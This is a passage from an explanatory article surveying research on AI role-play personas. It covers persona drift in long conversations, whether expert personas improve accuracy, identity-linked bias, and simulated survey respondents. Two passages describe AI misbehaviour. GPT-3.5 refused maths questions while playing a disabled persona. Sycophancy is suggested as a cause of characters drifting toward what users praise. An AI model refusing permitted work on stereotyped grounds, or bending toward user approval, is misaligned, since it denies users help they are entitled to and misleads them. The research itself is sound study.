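If other models share this agreeable manner, some personas are much weaker tests than others. A model told to play a kind, conscientious nurse could pass by behaving as it usually does, whereas one told to play a careless, quarrelsome nurse would have to change its behaviour. The second model's score would therefore be better evidence of whether the persona had any effect.

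## Staying in character through a long conversation

Most of the tests described so far cover only a few replies, but people may talk to the same character for hours. Suppose a user chats with Ines Carrow, the lock-keeper, every evening for a month. A developer who wants her to be consistent could mean four different things:

- Her replies agree with her profile. She never mentions a living husband, because the profile makes her a widow.
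- Her traits last through the conversation. She is as dry and suspicious in the fiftieth exchange as in the first.
- Her traits carry over to other conversations and other languages. She is the same woman tomorrow, and in French.
- Her actions match her words. After swearing never to board a train, she doesn't buy a ticket when the model gets control of a booking site.

A model can stay in character in some respects and fail in others. By the fiftieth exchange, Ines could sound like a cheerful travel guide without having contradicted any fact in her profile. Researchers call the gradual loss of an assigned persona during a conversation persona drift. Wang and colleagues still list it among the field's main difficulties in their January 2026 survey, and warn that a character's personality may even collapse. *AgentPersonaBench* covers part of the gap between a character's words and actions,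 but its tasks are short.

### Eight rounds of self-chat

Later work on drift often cites a test by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of the same chatbot separate system prompts and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy played the user and the other was under test. Then, for each round in the transcript, they replaced the user's message with a prepared question and had the tested copy answer again.

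A short program, rather than a model judge, scored each answer from 0 to 1. With the system prompt "Always reply in French", for example, the model was asked what a tourist does in London, and the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French. The 100 system prompts covered characters to play, facts to remember, languages, answer formats and multiple-choice responses. Only some of them concerned personas, and Li and colleagues call what they measured "instruction drift".

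Across 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each copy followed its own system prompt less and less as the rounds went by. It also began to follow the other copy's instructions, which it could infer only from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 declined less, but its score still fell by 10%. Developers have long since replaced both models, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but the explanation that came with them is still in use.

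### Why the opening instructions lose influence

To compute the next token, a transformer (the type of network behind these models) draws on all the earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others. It does this in many parallel units called attention heads. In each head the weights α add up to 1, so a system prompt of *n* tokens receives the share

π = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ

Li and colleagues tracked one attention head of LLaMA2-7B through 12 conversations. The share of its attention that went to the prompt stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next one. They call this attention decay. If the head had spread its attention evenly, the prompt's share would have fallen gradually as the conversation grew. A 100-token prompt would get 10% of the attention when the text reached 1,000 tokens and 1% at 10,000.

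They explain the pattern geometrically, with a proof for a simplified transformer. The model represents each token as a vector and builds its reply from mixtures of the vectors already in the context, so the reply stays within the narrow range of directions that the prompt set. The other speaker's messages add new directions and reduce the prompt's share of the context.

Li and colleagues hypothesise that attention decay causes drift, but they had only seen the two occur together. To counter the decay, they devised split-softmax, which replaces the prompt's share of attention, π, with π*ᵏ*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so that the total remains 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The method needs no extra training, but it does need access to the network's internals, which developers who rent a model over the internet don't have.

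They compared it with two other remedies. One repeats the system prompt before the user's messages, hidden from the user. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. To measure any loss of general ability from each remedy, they also tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

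All three remedies kept the model closer to its instructions but lowered its exam score, and stronger settings lowered it more. When the drop in score was similar, guidance worked remarkably well in the first round and then became less effective. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation but worse later. This comparison used only five system prompts, paired in every order.

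The success of split-softmax is consistent with the attention hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because extra attention would probably strengthen an instruction whatever had weakened it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that sycophancy may also contribute to drift, because training rewards models for the replies that people expect and approve of. A character who distrusts railways would then distrust them a little less each time the user praised them.

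### A hundred rounds with Gaston

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested newer models over much longer conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash and six open models of 4 to 49 billion parameters played eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Each conversation ran to 102 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT.

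In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character with questions such as where it grew up, and in the other half the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers cut each finished conversation at ten points, from before the first message to the end, and inserted test questions there. This let them run thousands of tests without generating a new conversation for each. A small model trained as a judge scored most of the answers.

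| What the researchers tested | Interviews | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, style and staying in role | Clearly worse only in the final rounds | Worse from round 7, with no recovery |
| Questions about the character's own life and skills | Worse | Worse, by a similar amount |
| General tasks, such as converting a number to binary | Better, approaching the model with no persona | Better at first, then worse |
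| Refusing harmful requests | More often | More often |
| Refusing harmless requests | More often | Less often |

As the conversations went on, the characters reverted to the default assistant rather than becoming incoherent. When the researchers gave the models a Big Five interview at later points, their answers had moved away from the character's personality and towards that of the same model with no persona. The context limit did not cause this, since every conversation fitted comfortably within the model's context window.

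A search for word patterns that distinguished the character from the plain model showed the same shift. At the start, these patterns included "Magnificent" for Gaston and "As an AI" for the plain model. After the full conversation, the search found 41% fewer such patterns (95% confidence interval of 36.5% to 45.7%). This figure is based on the number of patterns, so it doesn't mean that the replies were 41% less in character.

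Length alone can't explain these results, because interviews and requests for help still differed when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared conversations with the same number of tokens. The geometric account from 2024 could explain this difference, since a recipe has less in common with Gaston's profile than a question about his childhood does. But developers also train the default assistant to handle requests such as recipes, so these requests may bring out the assistant character directly. An interview instead reinforces Gaston's character, because every answer adds more text in his voice. The experiment can't separate these explanations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lends some support to the idea that tasks bring out the assistant. It reports that models with no assigned character drift from their usual manner when discussing philosophy and therapy, but generally not when coding.

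Larger models lost less of the character. The loss was still statistically significant in the largest ones, including Gemini.

Some of these changes would be improvements if the character didn't matter. At the start of a conversation, models playing a character complied with more harmful requests than the plain model did, but by the end they refused about as often. The changes are a problem for products that depend on a role. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a Socratic tutor that is supposed to ask questions but gradually starts giving answers, which may well be correct but which the pupil no longer has to work out.

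The simulated user followed a script, so it never reacted to a reply or complained that Gaston had stopped sounding like himself. The scoring also calls for some caution. One of the researchers checked 250 of the judge's ratings. For knowledge, style and staying in role, the researcher's and judge's scores were within one point of each other 94% of the time. On general tasks, they agreed little more often than by chance (a kappa of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because both available answers were often acceptable. The general-task results in the table are therefore the least certain.

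### Breaks that an average hides

A single score for a whole reply can hide a lapse partway through, so Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, scored personas sentence by sentence. They give the example of two short essays by GPT-4o, which was told to be neither extroverted nor introverted. In one, the narrator describes coffee, some work, a short walk and an evening with a book. In the other, the narrator is thrilled by a morning with friends, then suddenly wants to be alone. Both essays average out to neutral, even though the second swings from extroverted to introverted.

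In their method, GPT-4o rates every sentence from 1 to 5 for the trait in question. Accuracy is the proportion of sentences in the right third of the scale. Internal consistency depends on *s*, the standard deviation of the ratings:

internal consistency = 1 − 2*s* / (5 − 1)

Another measure compares how much ratings vary when the model writes from the same prompt several times. The quiet essay gets full marks for accuracy and internal consistency, while the excitable one gets 0 for accuracy and 0.06 for internal consistency.

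Averaging scores over a conversation can hide detail, as the same arithmetic shows. In this invented example, two models each play Ines for ten replies, and a judge scores each reply from 1 to 5 for fidelity.

| Invented example | Marks | Average | Replies marked 1 | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 every time | 4.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 5 eight times, 1 twice | 4.2 | 2 | 0.2 |

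Model B has the better average, but in two of its replies Ines said she was a language model and offered to look up train times. For some users, one such reply is enough to break the illusion, as the word "champ" was for the man talking to an imitation of his stepfather. Model B would still score higher on many tests. In PersonaArena, for instance, each judge gives a whole scene a single mark for behavioural coherence.

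Shin and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3, with 15 personas that were high, neutral or low on one of the Big Five traits. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's sentences that were in character.

| Persona | Interview | Essay | Social media post |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, such as "conscientious" | 98 | 93 | 95 |
| Neutral, such as "neither conscientious nor careless" | 40 | 22 | 19 |
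| Low, such as "careless" | 82 | 60 | 43 |

Interview questions remind the model of its persona by mentioning the trait. With fewer reminders, models were worse at keeping up the less flattering personas. GPT-4o playing a close-minded persona kept 79% of its sentences in character in interviews but only 23% in posts. These results support the earlier suspicion that a careless nurse is a harder test than a conscientious one. Shin and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences has pushed models towards socially desirable traits. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments with GPT-3.5 agents, some personalities lasted better through a conversation than others, and telling a group of agents to debate made their personas less stable.

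The low scores for neutral personas are harder to interpret. Someone in the middle of the extraversion scale may well enjoy a noisy morning and then want an evening alone, but the method counts a sentence expressing either preference as an error. The method works best for personas at the ends of a scale.

Shin and colleagues tested single pieces of writing and saw no marked decline in consistency in longer ones, although later papers sometimes cite this study as evidence of drift. Among texts of 100 to 300 words, the number of sentences correlated only weakly with internal consistency (−0.31 or −0.12, depending on which sentences they counted). This fits the earlier observation that attention to the system prompt holds steady while a model writes one reply. Internal consistency correlated only moderately (0.44) with consistency across repeated attempts, so a model that keeps a steady character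 throughout an essay may produce a somewhat different character next time.

### What it costs to hold a character steady

Repeating the persona is the easiest remedy because anyone who can write a prompt can do it. Repeating a 100-token description in each of 100 rounds adds only 10,000 tokens, but a detailed profile of 3,000 tokens would add 300,000, more than would fit in many models' context windows. Shorter or less frequent reminders would save space. The full title of *Prompting Against Persona Drift* indicates that in September 2026 researchers were still comparing the timing and content of reminders.

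Better memory might help by reducing the amount of text that competes with the persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest giving the model only the character's description and the parts of the earlier conversation relevant to the current question, but they haven't tested this. Wang and colleagues describe a system called PsyMem, which defines a character by 26 psychological indicators and trains the model to connect its replies with the character's memories. They say PsyMem makes behaviour much more stable over time, but they give no figure.

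A memory store can also preserve the drift. If Ines spent yesterday evening talking like a travel guide, the system may retrieve those lines today as examples of how she speaks. *ContextEcho* (2026) also reports that condensing the conversation did not reliably reset the default assistant's drift in long coding sessions.

Training can make a model more resistant to drifting out of character. Li and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B paid more attention to its system prompt after training on human feedback, although its attention still decayed. Shi and colleagues trained a model on pairs of scenes to prefer the higher-scoring performance. Their scenes end once the character has shown enough of itself, so a better score is little evidence of how the model would perform in the hundredth round. Sturgeon and colleagues' work on historical figures is more encouraging. Deeper training made their model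 much more ready to defend a character's beliefs when challenged, though a single challenge is much easier to withstand than a long conversation.

Staying in character may make a model less useful for other tasks. In *Persistent Personas?*, models with a persona followed general instructions less well than the same models without one, and the gap closed mainly because the persona wore off. The trade-off was smaller in larger models. Part of it comes from the scoring, because the judge is instructed to put accuracy first. For example, a model playing Gaston faithfully should respond to a request to convert a number to binary by boasting about his antlers and failing to do the conversion, but the judge would penalise that answer. Such an answer may be acceptable in a game, but a tutor needs to stay in character and still get the sums right.

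### Drift or development

A character who never changed would also be unfaithful. Song and colleagues test whether characters change in the right way, but they can check the answers against a novel, and an open-ended chat has no such reference.

The cause of a change in a character is a better guide to whether it is drift than its size. Suppose Ines starts speaking kindly of the railway after the user tells her how a train brought a doctor to a sick child in time. She has a reason, which she can give if asked, and she is still rude about the timetable. If she speaks kindly of the railway after fifty requests for recipes, nothing in the conversation explains the change. A developer could check by running a second conversation of the same length without the story about the doctor. If Ines softens there too, and sounds more like the plain model in other ways, the change is drift.

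Automatic measures can't easily make this distinction. *SPASM* (2026) describes one that asks the model the same questions before every turn, in a separate call that isn't added to the conversation. It then converts the answers to vectors and measures how far they have moved from the original ones. A well-motivated change of mind would increase this distance just as drift does. The method limits this problem by asking only about attributes that should stay fixed, which someone has to choose in advance. PersonaArena builds in a similar decision by letting the main character's beliefs about itself change during a scene while keeping those of the supporting characters the same.

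Researchers have made progress within single conversations on long-term consistency, which the surveys called an open problem. They can measure the loss of consistency round by round, and they know that it is faster during everyday tasks and smaller in larger models. They have no remedy without drawbacks. The models in *Persistent Personas?* date from 2025, so the size of the effect in the strongest models of late 2026 is uncertain.

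A hundred rounds in one sitting don't test consistency over months, because what a character remembers from one evening to the next depends on the software. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran their tests in English and started every conversation afresh, so their results don't show whether Ines would stay in character in French or after a month of conversations. Researchers could test this by asking her the same twenty questions every week, in both languages, and including a few tasks in which she has to act on her answers.

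## What an assigned persona does to accuracy

Many people who tell a model "You are an expert tax adviser" want better tax advice and have no interest in the character. The persona could change the answer's tone, the model's effort (how much working it writes out and whether it attempts the question at all), and its correctness (how often it is right). An answer can sound more professional and still give the wrong figure, so only a study that checks the answers can show a gain in accuracy.

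### The evidence for expert personas

Chen and colleagues write that giving a model a persona often improves its performance on tasks that need specialised knowledge tied to that persona, although they accept that not every persona helps. They cite three studies from 2023 in support.

In ExpertPrompting, a method by Benfeng Xu and colleagues, the model writes a description of an expert and then answers as that expert. Xu and colleagues tried it with GPT-3.5 on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. Chen and colleagues cite this work when they say that an expert persona might make responses longer, deeper and better. Longer answers reflect more effort but aren't necessarily more accurate, and many everyday instructions, such as a request for tips on healthy living, have no single correct answer.

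Aobo Kong and colleagues tested role-play prompting on twelve sets of problems with checkable answers, mostly in arithmetic and reasoning, so their work bears more directly on correctness. Some of the roles had nothing to do with expertise. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) notes that the model played the coin in a coin-flipping task. A coin has no knowledge to contribute, so any gain from that role must have another cause. The role may have increased the model's effort by leading it to follow each flip in turn.

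Tseng and colleagues similarly say that role-playing improves performance in medicine by drawing on medical knowledge the model already has. But the diagnostic method they praise, which they compare with standard prompting, also makes the model imitate a doctor's reasoning. MedAgents, another of their examples, takes each case through five stages, from gathering experts to a final decision. Both methods change the procedure along with the role. As with teams of software agents, a fair test of the role would keep the procedure and remove the job titles.

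Luz de Araujo and colleagues searched an archive of language-technology papers in October 2024, followed the citations, and found 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, often without naming the version, and some did not test the model without a persona for comparison.

### A study that reversed its conclusion

Chen and colleagues also say that social roles improve performance on a wide range of tasks, citing a study whose current version concludes the opposite. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) report that roles in the system prompt don't make models more accurate. The survey cites the first version, from November 2023, which had a different title: *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*

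| | First version, 2023 | Later version, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | FLAN-T5-XXL, LLaMA2-7b-chat and an OPT model | Nine: FLAN-T5-XXL, two Llama 3 models, Mistral-7B and five Qwen2.5 models |
| Roles | 162 | 162 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 2,457 | 2,410 |
| Wording around the question | LLaMA2 and OPT prompts mention "a role-playing context" only when there is a role | The same with and without a role |
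| Conclusion | Roles consistently improve performance | No role does significantly better than having none |

The later version doesn't mention the reversal. Zheng and colleagues changed the models, questions and prompts at the same time, so it is hard to say which change mattered most. The prompts may have contributed, because the few extra words that introduced a role to LLaMA2 and OPT in the first version could themselves have affected the answers.

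One test in the first version is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The researchers picked the role that had done best on one set of questions and compared it with no role on another set. The difference was highly significant for LLaMA2 (p = 2.9 × 10⁻¹²) but only just significant for FLAN-T5 (p = 0.029). The clearest evidence therefore came from LLaMA2, which the later version leaves out, and whose prompts with and without a role differed slightly apart from the role itself. Running LLaMA2 again with matching prompts would show whether the wording was responsible.

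The later version covers 112 occupations, such as lawyer and physicist, and 50 relationships, such as mother and friend. Most roles made no significant difference to accuracy, and some lowered it, as "ecologist" did for Mistral. None of the 162 roles affected two of the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than roles that didn't. "You are talking to a lawyer" also worked slightly better than "You are a lawyer", which is unexpected if the benefit comes from the model's own expertise.

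The models in this version had to reply with only the number of the chosen option, which made their answers easy to score but kept them from writing out their reasoning. If a role helps mainly by making a model reason at greater length, as it may have done on Kong and colleagues' problems, this test would miss the benefit.

Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy rose considerably when they chose the best role for each question after seeing the results. Chance could produce such a gain, so it doesn't show that each question has a right role. If ten people guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be correct 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The researchers' methods for predicting the best role in advance often did no better than picking one at random.

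### Experts, names and favourite colours

*Principled Personas* tests expert personas on a wider range of work, including open-ended mathematics problems. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions in total. They measured the effect of a persona *p* on a task *T* as

advantage(*p*, *T*) = *M*(*p*, *T*) − *M*(∅, *T*)

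where *M* is the model's accuracy and ∅ means no persona. An expert's advantage should be zero or more. A persona with no bearing on the task, such as a name, should have an advantage of exactly zero.

The table gives the average effects across all models and tasks.

| Persona | Example | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert in the task's subject, written by hand | An expert in biology | Small gain, not significant |
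| Broad expert, generated for the question | An expert in history | Small gain, not significant |
| Focused expert, generated for the question | An expert in ancient history | Significant gain |
| Niche expert, generated for the question | An expert in Minoan civilisation | Significant gain |
| Irrelevant detail | "Your name is Gustavo" | Significant drop |

Telling a model "You are an expert in" some broad subject, as people tend to do, therefore did not reliably improve accuracy, though it seldom reduced it. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, accuracy held steady or improved on 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did best, with focused experts raising its accuracy on 37% of tasks and lowering it on none. Gemma-2-27B did worse with niche experts, which lowered its accuracy on six tasks and raised it on three.

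The focused and niche descriptions may also help for a reason unrelated to expertise. A model wrote them after reading the question, so they can contain hints. One of the samples it worked from pairs a question about the area of a pizza with an expert in "computing the area of a circle", which gives away the method. Another task supplies a passage that contradicts known facts and asks for an answer based on the passage. Its sample persona is an expert in using the passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is the instruction the model needs. This was one of the tasks where expertise helped, or at least did no harm, in every model. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the hint without the persona, such as "This question is about the area of a circle."

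Irrelevant details had a surprisingly large effect. The researchers tried twelve names and six favourite colours, and recorded the result for the worst-performing name or colour for each model and task. The effect was significant on 14% (colours with the smallest Qwen model) to 59% (colours with Llama-3.1-70B and names with Llama-3.1-8B) of tasks, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Picking the worst name exaggerates the harm a typical name would do, but the average effect was also negative, so selection can't explain all of it. Larger models were no more robust to these details.

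Any change to a prompt can alter a model's answers, so some of a persona's effect could be ordinary sensitivity to wording. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, tested this by comparing 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more between personas than between paraphrases in all seven models and on all five datasets, so a persona's content matters, even if its effect is hard to predict.

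*Principled Personas* also tests possible remedies. One is to tell the model that attributes irrelevant to the task should not affect its answer. Another is to have it answer first without a persona and then revise the answer in character. These methods made the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, more robust while keeping the benefit of expert personas, but they made results worse in smaller models.

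Sometimes a persona ought to lower accuracy. A model playing someone with only primary schooling should struggle with questions that a graduate could answer, and a model playing Beethoven should be unable to write a quicksort. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that each additional level of education in the persona raised accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. The largest Llama and Gemma models usually followed the expected order, while the smaller models and the whole Qwen family mostly did not.

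### When a social identity lowers the score

A character with little schooling could reasonably know less chemistry, but a character's religion doesn't justify the same gap. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tested 19 personas defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics, such as "an Asian person", "a transgender woman", "a physically-disabled person" and "a lifelong Republican". They used 24 datasets covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine, law, ethics, sport and programming. They say there is no justifiable reason for any of these personas to score lower on any of the datasets.

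The experiments mainly used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Each persona's score on a dataset is the average of nine runs, three for each of three wordings of the persona instruction. The baseline was the persona "a human", which scored as well as using no persona.

Four-fifths of the personas did significantly worse than this baseline on at least one dataset. Accuracy fell by more than 35% on average for the physically disabled persona and for "a religious person". These are relative drops, so a 35% fall would take a score of 60% to 39%. The largest drop was 69%, for the religious persona on college chemistry. Its accuracy fell only 11% on high-school world history, so the model seems to have treated religion as a handicap mainly in science. The man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no significant overall drop.

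When asked directly whether a disabled or an able-bodied person is better at mathematics, GPT-3.5 answered that disability makes no difference. But when told to be a disabled person and given a mathematics question, it sometimes refused to answer, giving the disability as the reason. These refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors.

Suppose, using invented totals, that the model gets 60 of 100 questions right as a human and 39 as a disabled person. Of its 61 failures as a disabled person, about 35 would be refusals. That leaves 65 attempted questions, of which it got 39 right, or 60% again. Refusals would then explain the whole drop, as long as the refused questions were no harder than the rest. The share they actually explain depends on the real scores, and Gupta and colleagues report that personas also led to more reasoning errors in answers that never mentioned the identity.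 Those errors are worse for users, who can see a refusal but may not notice a wrong answer.

The wording of the instructions probably made the drops larger. One tells the model that its responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which encourages it to look for limits in those abilities. Zheng and colleagues' prompt, "You are a lawyer", includes no such instruction. The wording can't explain the whole result, though, because the assumption that a religious person's abilities don't extend to chemistry came from the model.

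Gupta and colleagues added instructions such as "don't make stereotypical assumptions" to GPT-3.5's prompts, but these did little or nothing to solve the problem. The remedies in *Principled Personas* worked better on large models, but that paper tested newer models and used names and colours, which carry weaker stereotypes than disability or religion.

The bias also differed between models, affecting every persona in the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 80% in Llama-2-70b-chat and 42% in GPT-4-Turbo. All three are now long out of date.

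*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) compares models' answers, with and without a demographic persona, to those of people from the matching group. The tasks were answering commonsense questions and judging whether a text is positive or negative. Personas changed the scores very little overall. They slightly raised scores for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, and lowered them for Qwen3. The persona of an older African American was particularly harmful to the scores of Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Medium, perhaps because it made the models rely on stereotypes.

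This study doesn't repeat Gupta and colleagues' experiment, so it can't show whether a current model would still do worse at chemistry when playing a religious person. A repeat should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a developer could train a model to stop refusing without making its reasoning more accurate.

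## Demographic personas as stand-ins for real people

A persona's religion may well affect its answers to an opinion survey, though it should make no difference in a chemistry test. Some researchers therefore use personas to simulate people they would otherwise have to recruit. They describe someone's age, sex, income or politics to a model, ask it a survey question, and repeat this for hundreds or thousands of descriptions. They then treat the answers as a sample of the public.

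Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, named this method silicon sampling. They took the participants in real American surveys and wrote a short first-person backstory for each, giving details such as party, race and sex. GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, then completed the text as that person. If *B* is a backstory and *V* is a vote, the method estimates

P(*V*) = Σ P(*V* | *B*) P(*B*)

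where the sum runs over all the backstories. The real survey supplies P(*B*), the mix of people. This corrects for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the country. The model supplies P(*V* | *B*), its estimate of how each kind of person votes.

A simulated survey can stand in for a real one only if it reproduces the average answer in each group, the amount of disagreement within each group, and the relationships between answers to different questions. Suppose a council asks residents to rate a proposed tram line from 1 to 5. If half the town's pensioners answer 1 and half answer 5, a model that makes every pensioner answer 3 gets the average right but hides how divided they are. If the survey also asks whether residents trust the council, a model could get the totals right for both questions but pair the answers at random, and so fail to show that opponents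 of the tram mostly distrust the council.

### Early hopes and early doubts

Argyle and colleagues' main test used the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The table compares the Republican share of the two-party vote among the survey's participants with GPT-3's estimate for the same people. The last column shows how often GPT-3 correctly predicted a participant's vote.

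| Election | Survey | GPT-3 | Votes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% |

These are impressive results for a model not trained for the task. However, the backstories included each person's party and ideology, which are enough to predict most people's votes. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans but only 53% of independents in 2020, little better than chance. The simulation also got the trend wrong. Between 2016 and 2020, the Republican share fell by 6.5 points in the survey but rose by 4 points in the simulation. This may be partly because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019 or because the 2020 backstories lacked two of the earlier details.

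To count matches, the researchers treated any probability above 50% as a Republican vote. Two people with identical backstories therefore always got the same predicted vote, so this comparison could not test how much votes vary within groups. In a separate test of how answers relate to each other, the researchers gave GPT-3 a person's real answers to eleven questions and had it predict the twelfth. The associations were close to those in the survey, differing by an average of 0.026 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1.

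Researchers questioned early on whether models reproduce the spread of people's answers. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of American demographic groups. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) cites their finding that some models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to give the most common answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked 200 times to pick one of two outcomes picked the same one every time, even though it correctly gave the split as 70% to 30% when asked once to describe the distribution.

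Researchers can therefore get a better estimate of the answers to a single question by asking the model for the percentages directly. But those percentages don't describe individuals, so they can't show how people's answers to different questions are related.

### Caricature and flattening

A simulated group can also differ from other groups too much. When GPT-4 posted about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it wrote mainly about identity, whereas as "a person" it wrote about electronics. Cheng and colleagues call this caricature and measure it in two steps. First, a classifier tries to tell the persona's posts from those of "a person" on the same topic. If it can't, there is no caricature. The second step measures exaggeration. GPT-4 also writes as the persona with no topic, and the researchers use the words that distinguish these posts from ordinary posts on the topic to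 define a direction running from topic to persona. If *c* is the average similarity of a set of posts to that direction,

exaggeration = (*c*(persona on topic) − *c*(topic only)) / (*c*(persona only) − *c*(topic only))

A score of 0 means the posts read like anyone's on that topic, and a score of 1 means they read like the persona talking about no particular topic.

The researchers tested 14 identities on 30 pairs of topics, each with a general and a specific version, and generated 100 posts for each combination. In the online forum setting, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. General topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving. A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. Female personas scored low, but GPT-4 praised a new vacuum cleaner when it posted as a woman with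 no set topic.

This measure compares GPT-4's responses only with its other responses. Real conservatives might bring politics into a discussion of health more than other people do, and only a comparison with them could show whether GPT-4 exaggerates this tendency.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared models' answers with those of 3,200 participants, covering 16 identities. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then checked which set of answers the models' answers were closer to. They used four models from 2023 and six similarity measures, giving 24 comparisons per question.

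When asked what life is like for members of the group, the models playing a White person were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons, against 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a nonbinary person. Two opinion questions gave 48 comparisons per group, and the models were significantly closer to the imitations in 32 for nonbinary people, 27 for people with impaired vision and only 15 for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The effect disappeared in narrower tasks, such as rating whether a message was offensive, where identity made little difference to anybody's answers.

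Angelina Wang and colleagues suggest that personas answer differently from the people they represent because of the training text. Writers seldom state their identity, so a phrase like "a blind person" may come from someone writing about blind people as easily as from a blind writer. Replacing "a Black man" in the prompt with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, but differences remained.

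They also argue that models flatten groups, because training rewards the likeliest wording and so hides differences between, for example, Black women and White women. They report this flattening in all four models. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more frequent, reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Some of the variety it adds is random and doesn't reflect how real women differ.

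### How much a short profile can explain

Even a model free of stereotypes can only use the information in the profile. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) used regression to measure how much of the variation in people's ratings of texts, for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony, the raters' characteristics could explain. Across ten datasets, this share (*R*²) ranged from 0.5% to 10.6%. For the 2012 presidential vote, with attitudes and behaviour included among the characteristics, it was 71.9%.

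In one dataset, where people rated how offensive comments were, the profile explained 2.9% of the variation. The rest came from the comments themselves, differences between people with the same profile, and chance. A better model can't recover information that the profile lacks. The exact limit is uncertain, because Hu and Collier's regression assumes additive effects and would miss, for example, an effect of age that exists only among men. But when *R*² is this low, a faithful simulation has to show nearly as much disagreement within each group as in the whole population. A model that gives every young woman the same answer lacks that disagreement, even if it gets their average right.

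Hu and Collier then tested models on 21 questions from the 2012 election survey, each with two sets of personal details. The models predicted answers better when the details explained more of the variation in people's answers. One of the best models, with 70 billion parameters, captured 81% of the variation that regression could explain. When regression explained less than 10% of the variation, the models' predictions were often worthless. This helps explain Argyle and colleagues' success, since an American's vote is unusually easy to predict from personal details.

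Accuracy also varies with the subject of the survey. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models on 11 public datasets. GPT-4 Turbo answered 84% of the multiple-choice questions from the election survey correctly. But when Llama 3.1 8B predicted workplace attitudes from the profiles of 3,025 employees, it was right only 21.9% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five options.

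The model did worst on stress, at 16.7%. Nearly 60% of the employees had chosen the lowest level, so always giving that answer would have been right more than three times as often. The model did best on job satisfaction, at 33.5%, but it could have scored well without using the profiles, by giving the high ratings that most people give. The employees and the model both mostly chose one of the two highest levels. If 40% of people choose 5, 35% choose 4, 15% choose 3, and 5% choose each of the others, two people picked at random will agree 31% of the time (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.15² + 2 × 0.05²). The score therefore doesn't establish that satisfaction is related to the profile, although Zhao and colleagues take it as evidence of this.

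Bisbee and colleagues, cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that simulated answers could have a similar distribution to human ones and still lead a researcher to different conclusions. Social scientists usually want to know how variables are related, such as whether stress falls with seniority, and the totals for each answer don't show that.

### Interviews and invented biographies

Learning more about each person is one way to overcome the limits of a short profile. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed people at length and built an agent from each person's answers. Their paper, first titled *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, is now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*.

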